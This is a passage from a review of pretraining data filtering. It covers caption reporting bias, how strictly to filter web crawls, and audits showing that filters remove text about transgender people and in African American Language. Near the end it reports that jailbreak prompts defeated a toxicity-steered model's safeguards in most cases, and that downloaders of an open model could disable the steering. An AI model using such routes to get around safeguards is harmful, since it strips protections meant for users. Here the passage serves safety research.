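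Neither survey can show that a dataset caused a result. Developers choose their data together with a model design and training length, and those who make newer datasets often use newer methods too. Statistical adjustment helps only with the differences that researchers record. The evidence also looks stronger than it is, because dozens of models trained on the same dataset provide only one case of that dataset. A proper test would be to train the same model on filtered and unfiltered datasets of equal size, then measure both associations and worst-group accuracy. The 5-billion-pair experiment comes close, but it measured the preference for one gender rather than the link between gender and occupation.

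### What captions leave out

Collecting more web data can't supply information that people don't write down. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied reporting bias, the tendency to leave out facts that seem obvious or unimportant. For example, someone posting a photo from a football match will write that they are at the game, not that 37 people are standing behind a field. The researchers used theories of conversation to predict that captions would rarely mention position, number, time or what is absent from the picture.

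Researchers searched LAION's 2 billion English captions for words such as "left of" and "before", then checked samples by hand to see whether the words described the picture. They estimate that 1.7% of captions give a count, 0.2% describe a relation in time, 0.1% describe a position, and 0.1% describe an absence. By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2%.

Kamath and colleagues tested 32 CLIP-type models trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion image-text pairs from LAION. Counting improved with scale, although reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more compute. Judgments of position and time did not improve, and negation improved very slightly. In the negation test, models had to pick the one true caption out of four, with captions such as "a photo of a car that is not red". They scored between 11% and 16%, below the 25% expected from guessing,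 because they tended to ignore the "not".

Adding captions translated from other languages did not solve the problem. The model trained on them did better on negation but worse on the other three skills, especially counting. Speakers of other languages seem to leave out the same kinds of detail, though they may notice different things in a picture.

The study examined reasoning skills, not groups of people, but the same habit could affect how captions describe people. If writers mention someone's race or gender only when they find it unusual, a larger crawl will repeat that pattern. Kamath and colleagues did not test this.

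The researchers did test asking annotators for these details as a remedy. They gave paid annotators 100 pictures from MS-COCO and one of four sets of instructions. The table shows the percentage of captions that contained each kind of detail.

| Instructions | Position | Number | Absence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MS-COCO instructions | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (ask for counts and positions) | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
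| PixMo (ask for counts and positions) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| New instructions (ask for all four) | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

People supplied these details when asked, but asking for one kind did little to bring out the others. Longer captions did not help with absence or time either. A team has to know what is missing before it can ask for it, which is easier with counting than with a wrong that nobody on the team has noticed.

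The evidence that such captions improve a model is more limited. Kamath and colleagues further trained LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures, on about 26,000 examples. When 39% of the examples involved counting, its score on the counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same number of ordinary examples. The counting examples came from an existing set of questions, because the researchers couldn't afford to collect captions with their own instructions on a large scale. Commercial models from 2024 already scored above 90% on counting or position, so web captions don't limit what models can learn, but the models' developers have not disclosed what data made the difference.

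## Deciding how much of a web crawl to keep

Developers who crawl the web usually throw most of the text away before training. Li and colleagues kept under 2% of the web text in DCLM-Pool. A developer with a fixed budget can train on only part of such a pool, so it makes sense to pick the most useful part. But a strict filter may leave too little text for a larger model, and in 2026 three researchers at Stanford found that using no filter worked best when they had enough computing power. Other recent experiments favour strict filters. All of these experiments measured how capable the model became, and none measured whose writing the filters removed.

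### What each filter removes

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from DCLM-Pool and measured how much of it survived the filters that Li and colleagues had used. They ran each of the first three filters in the table separately on the whole sample.

| Filter | What it keeps | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English only | Documents that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
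| Repetition only | Documents with few repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words only | Documents with at least two uses of words such as "the", "and" or "with" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb rules | Documents that pass all three filters and several similar ones | 13% |
| Full DCLM pipeline | Documents that also survive deduplication and a quality filter | 2.1% |

The repetition filter is meant to remove pages that repeat the same text, such as spam. The stop-word filter is meant to remove pages without ordinary English sentences, such as lists of product names. If the three filters worked independently, they would leave 0.282 × 0.453 × 0.504 = 6.4% of the text. The RefinedWeb rules, which are modeled on an earlier corpus of that name, add further filters to these three and still leave twice as much, so the filters must often reject the same pages. For example, a page in Japanese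 will fail both the English filter and the stop-word filter.

Deduplication then removes copies of the same text, and the quality filter ranks what remains. These two steps discard about five-sixths of the text that passed the rules.

### How a quality score works

A quality filter needs examples of good text. Li and colleagues used answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, together with a set of instructions and model-written answers. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual method. Developers turn each document into an embedding and train a classifier to tell the good set from ordinary web pages. They then score the whole crawl and keep the documents with the highest scores. An ideal classifier would give each kind of document this score:

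score = share of the good set ÷ (share of the good set + share of the web)

Suppose explanations of scientific ideas make up 1% of the good set and 0.1% of the web, while news reports make up 4% of the good set and 8% of the web. The explanations score 0.91 and the news reports 0.33, although the good set contains four times as many news reports. The filter therefore gives higher scores to text that is rare on the web, even when other text is more typical of the good set.

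Nait Saada and colleagues filtered a large web corpus with five different good sets and trained models with 350 million parameters on the filtered text. Keeping a smaller share of the corpus generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions. The exception was a good set of mathematical pages, where the strictest filter lowered accuracy, probably because it selected text that was too specialised.

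For four of the five good sets, all except ARC-Easy, loss on the good set fell at first and then rose as the filter became stricter. For two of those four, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the good set worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. When the researchers divided one good set into tenths by quality score, stricter filtering kept improving predictions for the top tenth but made them much worse for the bottom tenth.

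Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that quality filters help mainly by removing bad text. They also recommend using small, good sets to train filters rather than models, because such sets lack variety. Their main experiment on the second point is less convincing than it sounds. They wanted to compare filtered web text with a good set large enough for pretraining, but nobody has trillions of hand-picked tokens, so they used the top 20% of the crawl as a substitute. A model trained on that substitute answered 50.1% of test questions correctly, compared with 53.8% for a model trained on the top 1% from a second round of filtering, which shows only that a stricter filter beat a looser one.

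### Training on everything

Most filtering experiments give every dataset the same amount of training. Mohri and colleagues instead looked for the lowest loss that a dataset could produce with any model size and any length of training:

best loss for dataset D = minimum over model sizes M and training lengths N of loss(D, M, N)

Training on all 240 trillion tokens of DCLM-Pool was too expensive, so the experiments used random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens. The models had 15 million to 7 billion parameters and trained on the same text many times. The main measure was average loss on three collections of English text: cleaned web pages, educational web pages and text written by a language model.

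On the smallest sample, when computing power was limited, training on the unfiltered text gave worse results than training on any filtered version. The smallest model still did worse with unfiltered text than with four of the five filtered versions after 100 billion tokens of training, about 150 passes through the sample. But models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with the unfiltered text than with any filtered version, and larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss came from a model with a billion parameters trained on the unfiltered text.

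This comparison could be unfair to the full DCLM pipeline, which left only about 14 million tokens of the sample. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-filtered text, more than the RefinedWeb rules had left. The unfiltered sample still performed better. Results on three question-answering tests were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

To find out how much junk a model could tolerate, the team took extra web documents, shuffled the words in each one, and added up to eight times as much shuffled text as original text. Every amount they tried harmed the smallest model, but a model with 330 million parameters ended up better with the shuffled text than without it, except at the largest amount, where training stopped before the model had caught up. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris", so a model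 can learn something from it. Strings of random letters contain no such information, but they too did less harm to larger models.

Mohri and colleagues suspect that a large model has room to process junk separately from good text, while a small one has to use the same parameters for both. They proved that this happens in a much simpler model, a linear one that learns several tasks with clearly distinct inputs. The tasks don't interfere with each other if the model has enough capacity, but the error has to rise if it doesn't.

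### When bad text does lasting harm

False statements are a different problem from junk. If a model often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen, nothing in the sentence marks it as something to ignore. Mohri and colleagues derived a formula for how much a filter helps in such cases, assuming that a well-trained model answers a question according to the mix of answers in similar training text:

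reduction in loss = −log(p + (1 − p) × w ÷ r)

Suppose a filter keeps half of the relevant text that gives the right answer and a tenth of the relevant text that gives a wrong one. If only half of the relevant text is right before filtering, the filter reduces the loss by 0.51. If 95% is right, it reduces the loss by only 0.04. A filter that keeps a larger share of the wrong text than of the right text makes the model worse.

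The value of filtering therefore depends on how often the web is wrong. Mohri and colleagues searched the crawl for documents related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model classify them. In astronomy, they found an average of 2.03 documents per question that supported the right answer and 0.14 that contradicted it. For world religions, the averages were 5.89 and zero. These results are reassuring for exam questions with unusual keywords, which are easy to search for. They don't show that the web is equally reliable about vaccines or elections, where people have more reason to spread falsehoods.

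### From a small sample to the whole crawl

With a larger pool, a model needs much more training before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. The table shows when a billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text first beat the same model's best result on text filtered with the RefinedWeb rules. The operation counts use the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

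| Size of the pool | Passes needed | Tokens processed | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | About 1 | 0.7 billion | 4 × 10^18 |
| 2 billion | About 3 | 6 billion | 4 × 10^19 |
| 10 billion | About 10 | 100 billion | 6 × 10^20 |

With a pool 15 times as large, unfiltered text thus needed about 150 times as much compute to give better results. With a smaller model, it may never do so. At 80 million parameters, unfiltered text gave better results on the smallest pool but apparently never would on the largest.

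Mohri and colleagues extended this trend to the 240 trillion tokens of DCLM-Pool, first assuming 600 training tokens per parameter, in line with DeepSeek's recent models, and then assuming four passes through the pool. In both cases, they predicted that unfiltered text would overtake text filtered with the RefinedWeb rules at about 10^30 operations. The agreement is less reassuring given the training runs it implies. At 10^30 operations, the first assumption implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained on some 40 passes through the pool, and the second implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters. For comparison, MAI-Base-2, one of the largest models with a published size, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

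Current training runs are far smaller. Mohri and colleagues put the largest, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, and the research institute Epoch AI gives the same figure for the largest known run. Newer estimates are somewhat higher. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), a New York Times article in Italian translation, gives nearly 10^27 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 for the largest models of 2026. But according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic says that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10^26, including later training.

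The forecast is therefore about a thousand times the compute of the largest current runs. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, going from 10^27 to 10^30 would take a little over four years. Mohri and colleagues cite a slower forecast of 10^29 by 2030.

The date is much less certain than this arithmetic suggests. The largest pool in the experiments was 24,000 times smaller than DCLM-Pool, and 10^30 operations is more than a billion times the compute in the last row of the table. The points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic plot, but extending that line so far would turn a small error in its slope into a very large error in the forecast. The forecast also covers only the RefinedWeb rules, and Mohri and colleagues made none for the full DCLM pipeline.

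Other conditions would differ at full scale. The experiments used dense models, in which every token passes through all the parameters, while many of the largest recent models are mixtures of experts. A complete crawl contains a higher proportion of duplicates than a small sample. Newer crawls contain more text written by AI, and Mohri and colleagues don't know whether that will matter.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Lower loss on unfiltered text might not lead to a better finished model. A comparison based mostly on loss could also undervalue strict filters like those of Nait Saada and colleagues, which raised test scores while making some predictions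 worse. Because all the test text was English, the experiments don't show what unfiltered text does for other languages, even though more than 70% of the sample failed the English filter.

### Repeating a small German core

English has so much text online that a strict filter can still leave trillions of tokens. For most languages, a developer who filters strictly has to train on the remaining text more than once. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) tested whether this is worthwhile in German. They started with 496 million German web documents from which other researchers had already removed duplicates and some of the worst text. They then trained classifiers to judge whether each document was coherent, informative and educational, and called the documents that met all three standards the "dense core".

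The first models each had 350 million parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, including repeats. The table gives average accuracy on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and comprehension.

| Training text | Different tokens | Passes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 100 billion | 1 | 34.4% |
| Coherent documents | 100 billion | 1 | 36.5% |
| Informative documents | 65 billion | 1.5 | 38.0% |
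| Educational documents | 33 billion | 3 | 38.6% |
| Dense core | 28 billion | 3.6 | 39.2% |
| Random sample, then dense core | 78 billion | 1.3 | 37.6% |
| Another team's strict filter | 21 billion | 4.8 | 33.1% |

The dense core beat the random sample by nearly five points, although it contained only about a quarter as many different tokens. The lead was slightly larger for models with a billion parameters. The dense core still did better when the researchers doubled the training to 200 billion tokens, so that one model went through the dense core about seven times while another kept training on new documents. They also trained the models to follow instructions and had three larger language models grade the answers. After 100 billion tokens of pretraining, the billion-parameter model trained on the dense core answered 24% of prompts correctly, compared with 18% for the one trained on the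 random sample.

The last row of the table shows that a strict filter can also make a model worse. Aynetdinov and colleagues blame the weaker models that the other team used to judge documents. The choice of tests may also have helped the dense core. Its largest gain, more than nine points, was on ARC-Easy, and a filter that selects educational text will suit school science questions. But the choice of tests can't be the whole explanation, because the dense core did better than the random sample on all six tests, including one where the model has to supply the missing last word of a story passage.

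*Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea, 2025) reports a similar result in a language with less text. The team continued training an existing model with 7 billion parameters on either filtered or unfiltered Romanian web pages, using the same number of tokens. The filtered pages led to higher scores on all three tests. But the filter left only 6.43 billion tokens, partly because the team chose a strict threshold to save on computing. By the old rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that would be enough for a new model with about 320 million parameters. The team says that training a large model would take more data.

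### Why the experiments disagree

The German and Stanford experiments tested very different situations, which may explain why their results appear to contradict each other. The German collection contains roughly 385 billion tokens, judging by the size of the random sample. The longest training run on random documents used the model with 350 million parameters and covered 200 billion tokens, or about half a pass through the collection. In the Stanford experiments, a model about three times as large needed around ten passes through a much smaller pool before unfiltered text outperformed filtered text. If German behaves at all similarly, the German runs were too short for the random sample to catch up.

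The strict filters also left very different amounts of text. The German dense core has 28 billion tokens, or 28 for each parameter of the billion-parameter model. Mohri and colleagues trained a model of the same size on the 87 million tokens that the RefinedWeb rules left from their smallest pool, which is less than a tenth of a token per parameter. A model can learn a good deal from reading 28 billion tokens seven times, but it gains much less from reading 87 million tokens hundreds of times and eventually starts to memorise them.

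Nait Saada and colleagues avoided the issue by always keeping enough text to train without repeats. Strict filtering therefore never left them short of text, so their results describe the case most favourable to filtering. Even so, one of their side experiments suggests the same thing as the Stanford work. They scrambled the words in some documents and found that models trained on cleaner text could predict even scrambled text better. According to their fitted scaling laws, this advantage would largely persist in larger models, but with more training it would apply to fewer combinations of clean and scrambled text.

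Earlier work supports this explanation. Mohri and colleagues cite *Scaling laws for data filtering* (Goyal and colleagues, 2024), which found that models trained on images and text need looser filters as compute increases, and Fang and colleagues (2025), who found that repeating good text can work better than using more varied text when compute is limited. In *FineVision* (2025), Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues got better results with image-text instructions by keeping a broad collection than by filtering it aggressively, although their sources were existing datasets rather than a raw crawl.

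Differences in budget and available text don't explain everything. The Stanford team relied mainly on loss, while the other two teams relied mainly on test questions. The German filters also probably had less junk to remove, because the collection was already fairly clean. Someone would have to train the same models on the same German text for many more passes to find out whether the random sample ever overtakes the dense core.

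### Matching the filter to the budget

A developer can estimate how much a filter will constrain training by dividing the number of training tokens by the number left after filtering. The table gives this ratio for DCLM-Pool. The figure for the RefinedWeb rules assumes that they would leave 13% of the whole pool, or about 31 trillion tokens.

| Training tokens | Passes through DCLM-Baseline | Passes through text left by RefinedWeb rules | Passes through the unfiltered pool |
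|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| 15 trillion | 4 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 50 trillion | 13 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

With a budget of a trillion tokens, a developer won't finish the strictly filtered DCLM-Baseline dataset, so keeping more text would only replace better documents with worse ones. At 15 trillion, the size of Llama 3's training data, the developer would go through it about four times. Aynetdinov and colleagues cite earlier research by Muennighoff and colleagues in which the benefit of repetition began to decline at about four passes, although the models Aynetdinov and colleagues trained kept improving beyond that. At 50 trillion, the total for MAI-Base-2, the developer would need 13 passes and already has good reason to try a looser filter.

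Large developers can also add code, books, newer web pages and synthetic text, which delays a shortage. But the LessWrong post estimates that by 2028 the largest models will need about 4.5 times as much text as is available. Developers facing that shortage would have to weigh repeating good text against adding worse text.

The capability argument for strict filtering is therefore strong when compute budgets are small and weakens as they grow. For small models it remains strong even when compute is plentiful, as results for the 15-million-parameter model showed. Today's largest developers may do better with looser filters than DCLM's, but their budgets are still far below the level at which, according to the Stanford forecast, using no filter would work best.

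Developers usually compare filters on small models with short training runs, because testing each candidate on a full-sized model would cost too much. Strict filters look best under these conditions, so a developer who uses the winning filter for a much larger model could discard text that the larger model would have learned from. Testing at several model sizes, with enough training to repeat the filtered text as often as the final run will, would show whether the strict filter's lead shrinks.

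## Finding out whose material the filters remove

A filter that makes a model more capable may still discard one group's text far more often than another's. It can remove text about the group, such as news articles that mention transgender people, or text written by its members, such as posts in their dialect. Text about a group is easier to count because a program can search for words that refer to it. Web pages rarely describe their authors, so researchers have to guess from the language which group an author belongs to.

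### How each kind of filter comes to remove a group's text

The simplest filters remove every document that contains a word on a list. One such list, a set of sexual and obscene terms known as the Shutterstock list, was used to filter C4, a popular corpus based on a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. Because these filters ignore context, they can remove sex education pages along with pornography. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which such lists removed harmless text by queer people, sex educators and sex workers.

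Toxicity classifiers do take the surrounding words into account, but they learn from comments that people have labelled abusive or harmless, so they also learn the labellers' mistakes. If labellers marked a slur as abusive when queer people were using it among themselves, the classifier will tend to do the same.

Quality filters can disadvantage a group even when they aren't looking for abuse, because they give low scores to writing that differs from their examples of good text, however careful that writing is. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, examined a filter that favours text similar to Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites. It gave low scores to biomedical articles, academic papers and computer code. A dialect that rarely appears in encyclopedias could score just as low. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions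 for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, give the definition of quality as an example of how developers build their own values into a model.

These filters can give different results for the same sentence. Stranisci and colleagues found one in Common Crawl saying that people examining a wart "usually scrape off a tiny bit of the rough skin" to see the blood clots inside. The sentence passes the Shutterstock list and a list of slurs, because it contains no word on either, and it also passes HateBERT, a hate-speech classifier. But the toxicity classifier used for Dolma, an open training corpus, flags it, perhaps because talk of blood and warts is more common in insults than in polite comments. One annotator objected that removing the sentence would take health information away from people with warts.

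Stranisci and colleagues did not score the sentence for quality. A filter trained on simple explanations, like the one used to build DCLM-Baseline, would probably score it highly, while a filter trained on news reports might not. If the writer had given the same advice in a dialect, both word lists would still have passed it, but a quality filter might have scored it lower.

### An audit of four filters

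In June 2026, Stranisci and colleagues published an audit of these four filters. They took 102,727 English documents from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot and searched them for words about gender and regional origin. They also looked up named people in Wikidata, a public database, to find their gender and country of birth. For each group, the table shows the percentage of sentences mentioning it that each filter flagged.

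| Filter | Method | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | List of sexual terms | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Hatebase | List of slurs | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma | Toxicity classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT | Hate-speech classifier | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters flag marginalised groups too often, but for transgender people their figures support this only for the Shutterstock list. Hatebase and Dolma flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. Hatebase's lower rate isn't necessarily good, because its list lacks slurs against transgender people and so can leave abuse of them in the data.

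The filters differed most on sentences that mentioned Central America. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of them, while Dolma flagged 8.1%. A rate so close to 100% could come from a few pages with many similar sentences, and the comparison covered only 9,975 sentences across all regions.

The team also tested three guardrails, which are models that check what users ask a chatbot and what it answers. All three flagged transgender mentions 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones. A developer who uses both the Shutterstock list and such a guardrail could remove text about transgender people from training and then block the finished model from discussing them.

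Stranisci and colleagues describe these percentages as rates among 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, not as removal rates for ordinary web text. Counting only flagged sentences can show a gap between groups that a filter treats equally. Suppose the Shutterstock list flags 20 of every 1,000 mentions of transgender people and 20 of every 1,000 mentions of cisgender people. The other filters flag another 6 of the transgender mentions and another 21 of the cisgender ones. Among flagged sentences, the list's rate is 20 out of 26 (77%) for transgender people and 20 out of 41 (49%) for cisgender people. These rates are almost exactly the audit's figures, even though the list flagged the same share of each group's mentions.

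The published rates also don't quite fit the team's description. If every sentence had at least one flag, the four filters' rates for any group would total at least 100%. The rates for cisgender mentions total 77%, so the calculation probably included some unflagged sentences. The audit gives good reason to suspect the Shutterstock list, but it doesn't show how much more transgender material the list removes from a crawl.

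### What human readers would have kept

Two linguistics students on an internship, a man and a woman, then read 500 of the sentences. For each one, they decided whether to remove the document, and could also explain what harm might follow from keeping or removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged.

The most common reasons for keeping a sentence were that it gave practical information (76 sentences), expressed a political viewpoint (54) or represented a group (37). The most common reason for removing one was that it treated sex workers as commodities (41). The students did not always apply this reason consistently. They wanted to remove one advertisement for webcam performers but keep one for call girls in Hyderabad, because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented.

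The 88.5% figure probably overstates how often the filters are wrong. Stranisci and colleagues chose the 500 sentences to include many on which filters and guardrails disagreed, which are likely the hard cases. Two students also can't represent the range of views about what is harmful. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was only moderate (0.46, where 1 is perfect).

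The filters also miss abuse. One guardrail classified 2,948 sentences that had passed all four filters as toxic or demeaning. Some of those classifications will be wrong too, but a filter can remove too much harmless text about a group and still leave insults in.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the filtering methods those reports described. Consistent with the audit, they found that the filters reduced harmful content but also increased the under-representation of groups vulnerable to discrimination.

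### African American Language before and after filtering

To find a removal rate, researchers need to count a group's documents before and after filtering. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) could do this for C4 because it exists in versions with and without the Shutterstock list filter. They studied African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak and that has its own grammar. For example, "he be driving" means he drives habitually.

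| | Before the word list | After the word list | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |
| Documents labelled African American Language | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37% |

The list therefore removed documents with this label almost five times as often as documents in general. It also changed which features of the language remained. Sentences without a form of "to be", such as "he running", were the most common feature before filtering but much less prominent afterwards. Deas and colleagues suggest that the filter may affect some speakers more than others, since usage varies by region and class.

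The label is unreliable, however. It comes from a classifier that other researchers developed on Twitter posts. Three native speakers with training in linguistics checked 1,054 of the labelled texts. They found features of the language in 45% of the texts that the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Some of the 37% was therefore probably not African American Language.

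Deas and colleagues applied the same classifier to 12 corpora. The share of documents it flagged ranged from 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered corpus, to 0.007% in an earlier corpus with a similar name, and was 0.01% in DCLM-Baseline. In a comparison corpus limited to educational pages, the share was only 0.0009%.

They then tested 16 filters that judge language, toxicity or quality. From RedPajama-v2 they took equal numbers of documents in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, their term for the variety associated with white Americans. They put the filters' scores on a common scale:

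z = (document's score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of scores

Of the 16 filters, 13 gave African American Language lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions use Wikipedia as an example of good text, which is surprising given how formal Wikipedia is. A lower average makes removal more likely but doesn't show how much more likely. If a filter keeps only the top tenth of documents, the number from each variety in that tenth matters more than the average.

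In a separate test of different kinds of text, 11 of the 16 filters favoured transcripts of conversation over song lyrics and tweets. Such transcripts are a good record of everyday speech, but they are rare on the web. Deas and colleagues therefore think the choice of sources may have more effect than the filters on how much African American Language a corpus contains.

Keeping more text labelled as the language would not always help its speakers. Of the texts in filtered C4 in which annotators recognised features of the language, they thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from company accounts imitating the style to advertise products. The annotators judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, although their agreement on this was no better than chance. The word list had removed many texts that they considered inappropriate, as its makers intended.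 Simply dropping the list would bring back caricatures along with harmless writing.

### Images with captions in other languages

A language filter can also remove a group's material without anyone intending to judge the group. Pouget and colleagues found that models trained only on English captions did better on ImageNet than models trained on translated captions from everywhere, but worse on landmarks around the world. On the Dollar Street photographs, the English-only models recognised 29.9% of objects from the lowest-income homes and 62.4% from the highest-income homes. Training on translated captions narrowed this gap from 32.5 points to 27.4.

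The filter affected what the models learned from pictures as well as words. After seeing ten labelled photographs from each of six world regions, the English-only models placed 32% of other photographs in the right region, compared with 41% for the models trained on translated captions. On a set of pictures chosen by native speakers of five languages, the translated captions helped for Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin but made little difference for Tamil and Swahili.

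The main pattern remained when Pouget and colleagues removed about 60% of both datasets with a quality filter. Wang and colleagues later studied 100 billion pairs and found that a CLIP filter also lowered cultural scores, but they tested it on data that was already all in English, and three of them had also worked on Pouget's study. Wiedmann and colleagues repeated the warning about English-only filters but did not test it. The finding is two years old and later work agrees with it, but neither of these later papers independently replicates it.

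### What a model loses when toxic text goes

So far the objection has been that filters make mistakes. Some researchers go further and question whether developers should remove toxic text even when a filter identifies it correctly.

Longpre and colleagues trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 made without the original word-list filter. They scored each document with Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, and removed those above a chosen threshold. One version instead left out the least toxic documents. They then measured how often the models produced toxic text, how well they recognised it after training on labelled examples, and how well they answered questions on other subjects. The table shows the percentage change in each measure relative to a model trained on the whole corpus.

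| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

Stricter filtering made the models less toxic but also worse at recognising toxicity. Most of the drop in the last row comes from two tests made up of examples that people wrote to fool classifiers. The score on one of these fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the scores on the other two tests fell by less than two points. This loss matters for comment moderation, because people who post abuse often disguise it.

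The amount of text removed can't fully explain these results. The strictest filter removed 39% of the data, and losing that much text of any kind might make a model worse, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge for question answering. But removing the least toxic documents also reduced the amount of data, and models trained on what remained improved at both recognising toxicity and answering questions.

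Longpre and colleagues also tested the Shutterstock list. It removed 21% of the data and lowered toxic output by 26%, while the classifier, with a threshold of 0.7, removed 14% and lowered toxic output by 24%. A developer worried about the list's effect on transgender people or speakers of African American Language could therefore use the classifier to get a similar benefit while discarding less text, though the classifier has its own biases. Quality filters increased toxic output by 7% to 11%.

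These reductions may be smaller than they appear, because the same tool, Perspective, filtered the training documents and scored the models' output. If Perspective wrongly rates a dialect as toxic, a model that never learned the dialect will avoid it and score better, even if it is no less abusive.

### Adding toxic text to make a model easier to correct

Developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining, so Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* which training data gives the least toxic model after later corrections. They trained models with about a billion parameters on the same 20 billion tokens of C4, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for racist and sexist posts. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the total.

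Their main correction was steering. A model represents concepts as directions in its internal activity, so researchers can locate a direction that corresponds to toxicity and push the activity away from it while the model writes. Pushing does damage if the direction overlaps with other concepts. Li, Chen and colleagues measure this overlap as

entanglement of concept i = maximum over other concepts j of |cosine similarity of their directions|

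A tiny model had room for only four independent directions to represent 12 concepts, so some concepts had to overlap. A concept with little training data overlapped most, and adding examples of it reduced the overlap. The researchers expected a language model trained on more toxic text to separate toxicity more cleanly from everything else. As they predicted, simple classifiers detected toxicity slightly more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained with 25% 4chan text.

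The next table compares a model trained only on C4 with one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and a higher loss means the model has become worse at predicting ordinary text.

| Correction | Toxicity, C4 only | Loss, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
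| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

Without correction, adding 4chan text to the training data made the model more toxic. With weak steering, the model trained on 4chan text was less toxic than the C4 model was with strong steering, and it predicted ordinary text better. Training on example answers, which is closer to what most developers do, gave the 4chan model a much smaller advantage. Raising the share of 4chan text above 10% made the steered models more toxic again, though still less toxic than the steered C4 model. Li, Chen and colleagues say developers should find the right share by experiment.

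Several features of the experiment limit how far a developer can rely on it. The models were small, and adding 4chan text to the C4 text also increased the total amount of training text. Training a model with the same amount of polite forum text instead would test whether the insults themselves were useful. The experiment again used Perspective to score the output. The 4chan posts are also largely descriptions of minorities by hostile outsiders, so keeping them might make a model easier to correct but would not restore the minorities' own writing.

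Li, Chen and colleagues cite research showing that later training usually bypasses a model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it. They take this as a reason to teach the model about toxicity thoroughly. In their own tests with prompts designed to defeat safeguards, strong steering cut the prompts' success rate from 82% to 38.5% for the model trained with 4chan text, and from 80% to 46% for the model trained without it. But releasing such a model openly creates a security risk, because anyone who downloads it can turn off the steering and would then have the more toxic version without that protection.

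### Evidence for removing or weakening it

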